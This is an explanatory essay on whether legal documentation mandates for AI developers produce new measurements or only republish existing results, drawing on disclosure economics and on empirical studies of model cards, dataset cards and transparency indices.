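# Do documentation mandates change what AI developers measure?

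## What documentation mandates ask for, and how to tell new measurement from old results republished

A documentation mandate is a legal duty to write down, keep or publish specified information. Such duties are much older than artificial intelligence (AI). *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, lists American mandates covering loan terms, toxic chemical releases, the nutritional content of food and hospital performance. More recently, the European Union, California and New York have imposed such duties on companies that develop AI models. Depending on the law, a developer must describe its training data, record how it assesses risks, or publish the results of safety tests.

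A mandate can make a developer publish what it already knows, or lead it to investigate something it otherwise wouldn't have. Both effects produce a published document, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Research on the AI laws is at an early stage. For example, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which proposes simulating the market for AI tests, lists the European, Californian and New York transparency laws only as a possible case for such a simulation.

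### The documents

A model card is a short structured document on a model's uses, training, evaluation and limits. Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness as well as on the usual performance figures. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its nine headings, which cover the model itself, its intended uses, training data, test data, factors that may affect performance, the choice of metrics, quantitative analyses, ethical questions and advice to users. A developer can fill in most of these without running any tests. But Mitchell and colleagues wanted the quantitative analyses to include results for separate groups of people, so a developer that had computed only one overall accuracy figure would have to compute more.

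A datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset, covering why someone made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what uses it suits and who maintains it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that datasheets were modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2018) hoped mainly that writing a datasheet would make dataset creators reflect on what they were doing. They added that a datasheet was not meant as proof of what a dataset contains.

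The leading AI companies also publish longer documents. A system card is the long report a company publishes with a new model, describing what it did for that model, including safety tests. A safety framework is the company's published rules for how it will assess severe risks from every model and decide what safeguards those risks call for.

Some system cards contain alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended or does things like deceive people or take unauthorised actions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Most alignment evaluations measure propensities, such as whether a model will mislead its user to finish a task, rather than capabilities, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack. The same document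 describes the science of measuring either one as nascent, which will matter to any legislator who wants to prescribe a test.

### Report-only duties and test duties

Some mandates are report-only duties, which require a developer to disclose what it knows or has done but not to find out more. A test duty requires the developer to carry out a specified measurement, whether or not it must publish the result. One way to classify a provision is to ask whether a developer that has measured nothing could comply by writing "we did not test for this". If it could, the duty is report-only, however long the form. California's SB 53, the state's frontier AI transparency law, is mainly report-only. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is a test duty because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them.

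Ordinary product safety law also requires testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give two American examples. Bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but need not test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or find out whether the smoke is toxic. Rules like these produce only the measurements the regulator specifies. Where the manufacturer understands the product better than the regulator does, the specification may well leave out important tests.

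### Four responses to a mandate

Developers can respond to a mandate by measuring new things, republishing old results, avoiding measurement or not complying, and a large company may do all of these at once in different departments.

A measurement is new if the developer would not have run the test or recorded the quantity without the mandate. This can happen without a new experiment, as when a developer breaks down old test outputs by age group because the template has a row for age groups. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of its AI systems, argues more generally that documentation shapes which information becomes visible as well as describing a system.

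Repackaging puts existing results into the form the mandate prescribes. The result can be useful to readers or nearly worthless. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns of disclosures that technically comply but give readers very little information, such as a list of thousands of data sources in no order of importance.

Measurement avoidance means not testing, or testing less, because the developer would have to report the result or act on it. Non-compliance means failing to supply what the law requires, and it is not always deliberate. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines a form in which companies describe the AI they sell to American governments. Vendors who took part in the research pointed to long supply chains. A vendor that builds on another company's model can disclose only what that company chooses to share.

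Many studies of AI documentation measure completeness, the share of a template's fields that a document fills in, regardless of quality. Completeness is easy to measure across thousands of documents, but it cannot distinguish new measurement from old results republished. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections discussed evaluation results, so a filled field often contained no measurement. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that previously had almost no documentation, spending about 40 minutes and roughly 600 words on each. The completeness of those cards must have jumped, but it is hard to believe that anyone ran a serious evaluation in that time.

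The opposite error is also possible. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that a model-building tool appears to have generated automatically, and Liang and colleagues welcome such tools as a way of tracking emissions. An automatically generated field may well contain a number that nobody would otherwise have recorded, but a completeness score counts it the same as a paragraph pasted from an old paper.

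A simple identity shows what is missing:

reported tests = tests run × share disclosed

Suppose 100 models come out in the year before a law takes effect. Developers test 55 of them for some hazard and publish 30 of the results. The next year, they test 60 of 100 new models and publish all 60 results. The number of published results doubles, although developers test only 5 more models. If developers had tested 55 models again and published everything, the public would have seen 55 results, so 25 of the 30 extra results come from disclosure and 5 from additional tests. The table compares this outcome with some others that the same law might have had.

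| Outcome | Models tested | Results published | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 55 | 30 | 55% |
| Repackaging only | 55 | 55 | 100% |
| Repackaging with some new measurement | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Measurement avoidance | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Non-compliance | 55 | 30 | 55% |

In the measurement avoidance row, publication rises by a third even though developers have stopped testing 15 models they would otherwise have tested. A researcher who could see only the published results would count the mandate as a success.

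### Evidence that could separate them

The number of tests run before the law is hard to establish because 25 of those 55 results were never public. The most direct evidence would be a log of every test, with trustworthy dates, going back to before the law. *BMMS* (2026), a paper on measuring whether language models comply with rules of behaviour, uses the word "registration" only for a timestamped record that a third party can check for later alterations. It says that its own predictions, which the researchers fixed in their code before the runs, do not meet that standard. A test log that a company assembles only after a regulator asks for it has the same weakness.

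Even a perfect log shows when a test was run but not why. A test from the month after a law took effect may have been planned for a year, and AI companies might have tested more over the period anyway. Estimating the law's effect therefore requires a comparison group, such as developers just below the law's size threshold. If they also went from testing 55 of every 100 models to testing 60, the law probably added nothing. Good comparison groups will be scarce in AI, because a handful of companies build the largest models and most of them fall under the same laws. A company that runs a test to satisfy one jurisdiction will also sell the tested model in others, so comparing countries would tend to understate the effect.

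Kinds of test that first appear after a law names them can also be evidence of new measurement. If a statute prescribes an unusual ratio that no developer had any use for before, its sudden appearance in reports is hard to explain as old results republished. The inference is weaker for tests that companies might have run privately for years, such as alignment evaluations. A new test might also take staff and computing time from an old one, in which case counting only the kinds of test in the statute would overstate the gain. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality invest more in that aspect and less in others.

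### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Economists derived measurement avoidance from ordinary profit-seeking about forty years ago, when they qualified an older argument known as unravelling. According to that argument, a seller that knows its product is good, and can prove it at no cost, will do so. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next-best seller discloses as well. This continues down to the worst seller, which would make a mandate unnecessary.

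Dranove and Jin list eight conditions behind the argument, including that quality has a single dimension and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. AI markets fit these conditions poorly. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes, for example, that developers can pick which results go into a voluntary model card. The condition that matters most here is that sellers already know the quality of what they sell. A developer that has not run a test does not know what the result would be, and its decision to run one depends on what it will have to do with the result.

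Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) added the decision to test to the analysis in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1985 as "Quality Testing and Disclosure". For example, a product might be worth either 100 or 0 to every buyer, with equal chance. Neither the firm nor the buyers know which, but the firm can find out by running a test that costs it 5.

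Suppose first that a law requires firms to disclose any test result they have, and that the regulator enforces it perfectly. Buyers then know that a firm with no result has not tested, so they treat its product as average and pay 50. A firm does better by not testing, because a tested product sells for 100 half the time and for 0 the other half, which averages 50, or 45 after the cost of the test.

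Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. If buyers still paid 50 for a product with no published result, a firm could test, then publish a good result and sell for 100, or withhold a bad one and sell for 50. That averages 75, or 70 after the cost of the test, so firms test. Once buyers expect this, they assume a missing result was bad and pay nothing for the product. A firm that skipped the test would then earn 0, against an average of 45 for a firm that ran it. Every firm therefore tests, and buyers learn the truth about every product. Firms earn less than under the mandate (45 against 50), so in this example they would have reason to lobby for a report-only law.

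Later authors disagree about what the original model assumed. Dranove and Jin cite it for the case where testing is costly, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose every finding. Polinsky and Shavell, and Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, describe testing in the model as costless. The difference has little effect on the argument. If testing were free, the firm under the mandate would expect 50 whether it tested or not, so it would have no positive reason to test, and any cost at all would be enough to deter it.

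Polinsky and Shavell built a more realistic version in which the cost of testing varies from firm to firm and buyers cannot observe it. Some firms never test, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and pass as untested. Suppose that testing is too expensive for 20 firms out of 100. Under voluntary disclosure the other 80 test; 40 get good results and publish them, and 40 get bad results and say nothing. Buyers then see 60 silent firms, 40 with worthless products and 20 with untested products worth 50 on average. They pay about 17 for any of these products, which is too much for the bad ones and too little for the untested ones. Under a mandate to disclose known results, none of the 100 firms tests, so the number of tests falls from 80 to 0 and the number of published results from 40 to 0.

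Their full model is less drastic, because a firm can still profit from cheap tests under a mandate. Knowing how risky its product is helps it set a better price. In one of their numerical cases, 90% of buyers value a product at 5 and 10% value it at 7, and the product's harm is 4 with probability 0.8 or 6 with probability 0.2. Without a test, the expected harm is 4.4, and the firm's best price is 0.6, at which everyone buys. If it tests and discloses a harm of 4, it can charge everyone 1. If the harm is 6, it charges 1 and sells only to the buyers who value the product at 7. Testing raises its expected profit per buyer from 0.6 to 0.82, so it would pay up to 0.22 per buyer for the test even though it could not hide the result.

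Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate makes the best use of existing information, while voluntary disclosure produces more information. They found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

### What the result depends on

In these models, a firm tests only to affect the price it can charge. AI developers also test to find faults they can fix and to decide whether an AI system is ready, and they would still have those reasons under any disclosure rule. The prediction should therefore hold best for tests that help little with development and would embarrass the developer if the results were bad.

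The example also assumes that the firm knows no more than its buyers before it tests. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption. They describe a homeowner who suspects water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor before selling. If owners must disclose what they find, one with a suspicion has good reason not to look, because buyers can't tell that house from those whose owners had other reasons not to look. The same thing can happen in the product example. Suppose half the firms privately believe they have an 80% chance of a good result and the other half a 20% chance. The confident firms test, since that earns them 75. The worried firms would earn 15 by testing and 20 by staying silent, so the tests most likely to find a problem are not run.

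A mandate's effect also depends on enforcement and on buyers. The mandate discourages testing only because buyers can trust that a silent firm knows nothing, and they can trust this only if the regulator can discover what firms know. If enforcement is lax, firms can hide bad results again, so they regain some of the incentive to test but report less of what they find. Heavier penalties for concealment may not fix this. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller that already has an estimate of an asset's value, and finds that it discloses less often as the damages for withholding, or the chance of getting caught, go up. A laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad, suggests that real buyers are too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality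 may be higher than it is* gives the same lesson in its headline, that people think too well of products whose sellers say nothing. Trusting buyers weaken the pressure to test under voluntary disclosure, although in the example a firm facing them still gains 20 by testing.

Strict liability can remove the effect. Under it, a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so test results no longer influence what they pay for the product, and Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can use the results to estimate how much compensation it will owe. Under negligence liability, firms in their model take just enough care to avoid liability and never pay compensation, so the outcome is the same as with no liability.

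*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a 2026 workshop had a different worry, that developers without legal protection would suppress risks they had found but not yet fixed. The two views are compatible, because a firm gains from knowing about harm early if it must pay for that harm regardless of what it knew, but gains from knowing less if courts punish it for what it knew.

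The whole argument depends on firms choosing whether to test, and a duty to test removes that choice. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it, but they think regulators seldom know enough to regulate this perfectly.

The remaining way to reverse the result is to reduce what a firm can earn from an untested product. In the example, a firm under the mandate starts to test once the price of an untested product falls below 45, either because buyers grow wary or because a regulator steps in. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a regulatory rule for algorithms that make socially important decisions about people. Designers would have to calculate and disclose an error profile, meaning the rates of each type of error for the population and for its main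 subgroups, before they could deploy the algorithm. To the objection that a company may not know its error rates, they reply that this gap itself counts against the company, and that policymakers might ban the system until someone fills it. An untested product would then earn nothing, so the firm would do better to run a test that leaves it with 45 on average.

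## Voluntary model cards and transparency reports

Some AI developers published model cards and longer reports before any law required them to. Studies of these voluntary documents provide a baseline and some evidence on whether asking a developer to write something down leads it to measure anything, but they cannot show what a mandate does.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest survey is now mainly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues found that 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 had cards. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the models without a card had few users. The table shows how often developers filled in some sections of Hugging Face's optional template.

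| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers can describe training from memory because they chose the data and settings, but they usually have to run a test to write an evaluation section. The 100 most downloaded models were three times as likely to have an evaluation section, but this does not mean that popularity led their developers to test more. Two-thirds of the top cards had a citation section, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of close ties to academic research. Researchers normally have to evaluate a model before publishing a paper about it, so they would already have had results to copy into the card.

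Overall, 26.9% of filled-in evaluation sections discussed results, compared with 88.8% among the top 100. Combined with the shares in the table, this puts the proportion of cards that discussed how well the model had done at about 4% overall and 42% among the top 100. Both figures are probably too low, because developers often put results in tables, which Liang and colleagues removed before analysing the text. The results they found tended to cover a whole test set, without the breakdown by groups of people that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

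After adjusting for the type of model, the share of cards with a limitations section also fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, and the share with an evaluation section fell by about 0.1. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of 378 cards from July 2022 and found a section on metrics in 6.9% of them and a section on ethical considerations in only one (0.3%). In about 30% of the cards, the heading for training data, presumably left over from the template, had nothing under it.

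Environmental impact was the rarest section, but it was becoming more common. AutoNLP and AutoTrain generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections. These tools train a model for the user and write part of the card, and their users had a carbon emissions figure because the software recorded one by default. Only 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total, had an environmental section that a developer seems to have written.

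Automation alone doesn't have this effect. In 2020 Google released the Model Card Toolkit, which can copy statistics and evaluation results from a developer's code into a model card. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub and found only one repository that had used it to make a card. They suspect that the toolkit failed because it gives little help with the sections that need human judgement. A simpler explanation is that developers had to choose to use it, whereas AutoTrain users got the emissions figure without asking.

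### Prompting developers to write more

Two experiments tested the effect of improving documentation. In the first, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models and compared their downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while downloads in the comparison group barely changed. The other batch of 26 showed no clear effect, possibly because the following weeks included Thanksgiving.

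Liang and colleagues describe no new test of any of the 42 models. The experiment suggests that repackaging can be commercially useful, which may explain why some developers write cards voluntarily, but it provides little evidence about whether writing cards changes what developers measure. The Hugging Face employee who wrote the cards hadn't built the models and was poorly placed to start evaluating them. A developer who faced an empty evaluation section while still working on the model might react differently.

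The experiment by Bhat and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They first checked 132 documents against a list of 22 yes-or-no questions. About 35% had some discussion of ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% contained a concrete measurement to support it. They then built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns the user about empty sections before export.

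Sixteen data scientists took part, eight with DocML and eight without. The researchers told all of them about model cards and gave them a notebook with a poor, incomplete card. Participants then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the documentation for the one they preferred. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card.

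Three participants with DocML added a section on ethical considerations, and nobody in the other group did. One listed the sensitive features the model used and discussed how deploying it might affect two particular groups. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. A data scientist can write all of this by looking at the list of inputs. Bhat and colleagues do not report that anyone calculated error rates for different groups, the obvious new measurement. Two participants with DocML added a section describing how the data were distributed and may have run extra analysis for it, but the researchers did not count analyses separately from text.

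The group without DocML wrote mostly about evaluation, including performance figures, the test procedure and the test data. The DocML group added fewer sections overall. With 20 minutes per task, attention to ethics seems to have displaced some attention to performance, much as the theory cited by Dranove and Jin would predict for sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality. The numbers are too small to be sure. A technical fault also kept DocML from one of the three people who wrote about ethics until the end of the second task, so the difference between the groups may be due to two people.

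### Recent cards, and cards that a language model writes

Popular open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, now almost always have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. In January 2026, 498 had a card and 376 had fields on safety.

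The content has improved less than these figures suggest. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords, so a warning that the model may produce harmful content would count as much as a test result. They report that safety sections often give such warnings without explaining how anyone tested the model or how it failed. The number of keywords depended mainly on the developer, with many in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in this number. In the unravelling argument, buyers punish sellers who stay silent, but people choosing free models apparently don't, or at least not enough to be visible in the download figures.

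*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards and some mention of safety evaluation, often superficial, in roughly 65%. The gap between this 90% and the 15.4% from 2022 does not show that testing increased sixfold, because Liang and colleagues counted every card on the platform, including those for amateur projects, while Mamirov and colleagues picked 100 cards to cover a range of models. Defining a section is also difficult. Across these cards and the documents for five leading models, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about how to use a model.

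Even when a card contains a number, it may not be reliable. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 popular models for sentiment analysis, or classifying text as positive, negative or neutral, by reading their cards and running the models on public datasets. It concludes that about 88% of the developers had overstated their model's performance, and it found that 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. A developer can overstate performance without inventing anything, for instance by reporting only the dataset on which the model did best.

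The easiest way to fill in a model card is now to have a language model do it. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built two tools and tried them on 48 models. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template, using a language model instructed to add nothing and to write "Not available" in any section the original card doesn't cover. MCGenie writes a new card from existing files, such as configuration files and the research paper about the model.

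MCGenie can only repackage existing information, because it cannot run tests. Of the 48 cards it produced, 26 were entirely correct, and most of the others contained only minor errors, often because the language model had speculated or cited a source that did not support the text. The research paper mattered far more to the quality of the cards than any other input. Toma and colleagues chose models that already had long, detailed cards, so MCGenie would probably have less source material for a typical model.

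With tools like this, a developer could nearly fill an empty card in minutes, which makes completeness an even worse guide to testing than it was in 2022. The "Not available" instruction is useful because that entry under "evaluation" at least shows readers that the existing files contain no results.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The largest developers have more staff and money for testing than most Hugging Face users, and more reason to worry about what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses.) For the first edition in 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what companies had disclosed, and the average score was 37. For the second edition, described in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency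 Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), they asked 19 developers to submit reports covering the same indicators. Fourteen agreed, and their average score after several rounds of discussion was 58.

On average, each developer published new information on 16.6 indicators. Some developers said they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Of the voluntary exercises, this one is about the closest to a mandate, because a named outsider asked specific questions and published the answers. It therefore matters how much of the new information came from measurements the companies made in order to answer those questions.

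Most of the 233 new pieces of information that Bommasani and colleagues counted seem to be clarifications. The largest group concerned labour, mainly because several companies explained that they did not use workers to create training data. Another large group concerned usage policies, where a company only had to state its rules and how it enforced them. OpenAI's single new item was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate. AI21 Labs raised its score by 50 points without changing the model under assessment, Jurassic-2, which it had built before the first edition. It published Jurassic-2's first model card during the process, presumably from information it already had.

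The disclosures about computing are the easiest place to look for new measurement. Six companies gave new information about the amount of computation used in training, four about how long training took, four about energy, three about the type of hardware, three about who owned it and two about carbon emissions. These 22 items make up 9% of the total. A company knows what hardware it used without measuring anything, and it probably knows how long training took. The disclosures about energy and emissions are more likely to reflect new measurement, but they account for only 6 of the 22 items.

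Even these figures may have been calculated from old records. AI21 Labs put its emissions at between 200 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a range that suggests an estimate rather than a meter reading. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, stated that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 chip-hours and 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 207 tonnes. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would come to about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice what Writer stated. Either the chips were idle half the time or one of the figures is wrong. If Writer worked out its emissions because the researchers asked, it made a measurement it might otherwise never have made, though an easy and rather uncertain one.

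Companies also published new information about risks, some of which could have come from new tests. Bommasani and colleagues do not give the dates of the tests, so we can't tell exactly how many of the 233 items came from new ones. Developers disclosed adequate evaluations of risks less often than descriptions of them. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their model's risks and 8 demonstrated them with examples, but only 5 disclosed an adequate evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, and 4 did so for deliberate misuse.

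The companies said they left some indicators blank, despite having the information, because they feared lawsuits, especially over training data, or wanted to protect trade secrets. They said they lacked the information for others and would have found it costly to produce. A few indicators required information from someone else, such as a supplier of computing power that had not told them how much energy they used. A report-only duty could overcome the fear of lawsuits or the wish for secrecy, at least if regulators enforced it, but it would not help where the company had no information to report.

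### The fall in scores in 2025

The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), but this does not show that companies became 18 points less open, because the indicators had changed. The researchers removed or merged many old indicators and added more demanding ones on subjects such as water use and how companies acquire data. They also assessed a different set of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For 6 of the 13, they had to gather the information themselves, as they had for every company in 2023.

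Some of the decline was probably real. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Mistral's by 37, although Mistral had submitted a report in 2024 and did not in 2025. The clearest example is AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though the indicators for all three remained. The company may have stopped producing these figures or only stopped publishing them.

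One of the new indicators covers whether a developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests on which it reports results. A model that saw the test questions during training may be remembering answers rather than solving problems. Wan and colleagues found that no company disclosed this overlap adequately. Outsiders can seldom check, since they rarely have the training data. A bad result would undermine the scores that a company advertises, so developers might prefer not to investigate. But they also need to know whether their tests are misleading them, and some may well measure the overlap privately.

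Scores also depend heavily on what researchers count. In the 2025 index, xAI shared last place with 14 points out of 100. In the same year, Mamirov and colleagues used language models to grade public documentation for 50 AI models and put xAI among the leaders, at about 80%. Their scheme gives 45% of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, while a third of the index's indicators cover data, computing and other inputs. A company that publishes safety tests but doesn't disclose how it built its model will therefore do better under their scheme than on the index. The choice of what to count also affects Wan and colleagues' finding that companies which had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher, since most of that difference came from information about matters such as usage policies.

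The scheme used by Mamirov and colleagues usefully separates tests for deception from other alignment evaluations. Documentation of these tests was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50 models. Developers lost 148 of those points, more than on any other item, so most had published little or nothing on the subject. The grading covered only public documents, so developers may have run some of these tests without publishing them.

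### Why developers leave tests out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, came closest to finding out whether such tests exist, because they interviewed developers as well as reading what they published. They covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

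Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap is partly due to the method. The researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so a paper on bias would naturally contain a detailed test of bias, while a developer's release report got a zero for every subject it left out. Still, only 8% of developers' reports had anything on the working conditions of data workers and moderators, which outsiders can hardly investigate without the company's help.

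Reporting also declined over time. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the 4 models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. With so few models in each quarter, the averages are noisy, and the mix of developers also changed. But Reuel and colleagues saw the same decline when they compared successive models from the same company. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Meta knew how to run those tests, so lack of expertise cannot explain the change.

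The 10 interviews, held in September 2025 with staff of commercial and non-profit developers, suggest that companies' reasons for reporting little varied by subject. An interviewee from a commercial developer said that companies reported nothing on the environment because they did not want to look bad. Another said that their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but played it down because of the political climate. These are mostly decisions about what to publish, and the companies may still have some results. Other interviewees described tests that nobody had run. They said that many of the subjects had no good methods, that new ones took a lot of time to design, and that they lacked the research staff.

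Commercial pressure led to some testing. Interviewees said that companies put a lot of work into evaluating sensitive content, such as hate speech, because an offensive answer can damage their reputation. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another also named compliance with regulation as a reason to run them. These two remarks are the most direct evidence from the voluntary period that a law could produce new measurement, but neither interviewee was describing what their company had done under a particular law. The first remark is also about regulation that forces a company to evaluate its model, which is a duty to test, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect from a duty only to disclose.

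Developers cannot make some measurements, even if they are willing, because they lack the necessary data. To calculate its emissions, a company needs to know where its computing took place, because the same amount of electricity causes more pollution in some regions than in others. One interviewee complained that some computing providers would not give the zip code of their data centre. A law that required only developers to report emissions would not make providers disclose this information.

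## Datasheets and the training data summaries now required by law

Until recently, AI developers largely decided for themselves what to write about their training data. The EU began to require a public summary from providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and California began to require one for generative AI in January 2026. Comparing the earlier voluntary documents with the compulsory summaries is informative, but the summaries are often harder to check. A voluntary document usually describes a dataset that its creator is sharing, so readers can inspect the data, whereas the compulsory summaries often describe data that the company never releases.

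### What a datasheet asks

The 2020 version of *Datasheets for Datasets* contains more than 50 questions, and Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all of them before collecting any data. A datasheet is most likely to lead to new measurements when creators read the questions this early, because they can still arrange to record the answers.

Most of the questions need only recall. A creator should know who paid for the dataset, how the data were collected, whether the people in it consented and what licence applies. A few questions need more work:

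- how many items the dataset contains
- whether it is representative of some larger set, and how anyone checked this
- what errors, noise and duplicates it contains
- what share of it each group of people makes up, for example by age or gender
- how much computing, money and energy its collection took

No question covers overlap with test sets. The closest ones are about duplicates within the dataset and the recommended split between training and test data.

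Dataset creators can answer even the harder datasheet questions without measuring anything new. One question is whether the dataset identifies any groups of people, such as age groups. Creators are asked for each group's share only if it does, so a creator who never labelled anyone's age can answer "no". A creator can also list the errors that users have reported without checking a sample to estimate the error rate. If a legislature copied the datasheet into law, creators would still only have to report, not to measure.

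Gebru and colleagues filled in an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007. It reports that 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are white. Other researchers had produced those figures after the dataset's release by having three crowdworkers label each image. Gebru and colleagues took everything in the datasheet from existing sources and wrote "Unknown" where they found no answer, as on ethical review. The datasheet made the figures easier to find but did not prompt anyone to produce them.

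Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them through the document. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

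Hugging Face offers a simpler template, the dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. More than half had a card, but only 30.9% had one with any content. As with model cards, popular datasets were much better documented. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had content in all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

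The section of a dataset card most likely to contain a new measurement covers biases, limitations and social impact. It made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. Some creators did include counts in this section. The card for one audio dataset, for instance, stated that women were usually fewer than half of the speakers in each language. Yang and colleagues also asked five people to rate 150 cards, which scored an average of 1.21 out of 5 for explaining how the creators had processed the data.

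The difficulty of measurement cannot explain most of these gaps. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 321 dataset cards from July 2022 and found that 18% had information on who produced the source data and 12% on who labelled it. Dataset creators could often have supplied both from memory. A mandate could therefore make documentation much more complete before developers had to measure anything.

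### The two mandates

California's AB 2013, passed in September 2024, covers generative AI released since the start of 2022 and available to the public in California, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, and again for each substantial update. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law's text.

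Only one of the summary's 12 compulsory items requires a quantity, the number of data points. A developer may give a general range, or an estimate if the dataset keeps changing. Five items require descriptions or dates, such as the sources of the data and when the developer first used them. The other six are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. A careful developer might search its data before answering, but one that has trained on a large part of the web already knows that its data include both.

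The law defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer's summary must also cover its test sets, but none of the required items covers how much those sets overlap with the rest of the data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the bill originally required "a description" of the datasets, and legislators weakened this to a high-level summary after industry objections. They later allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. The bill had required little counting, and this change removed much of it.

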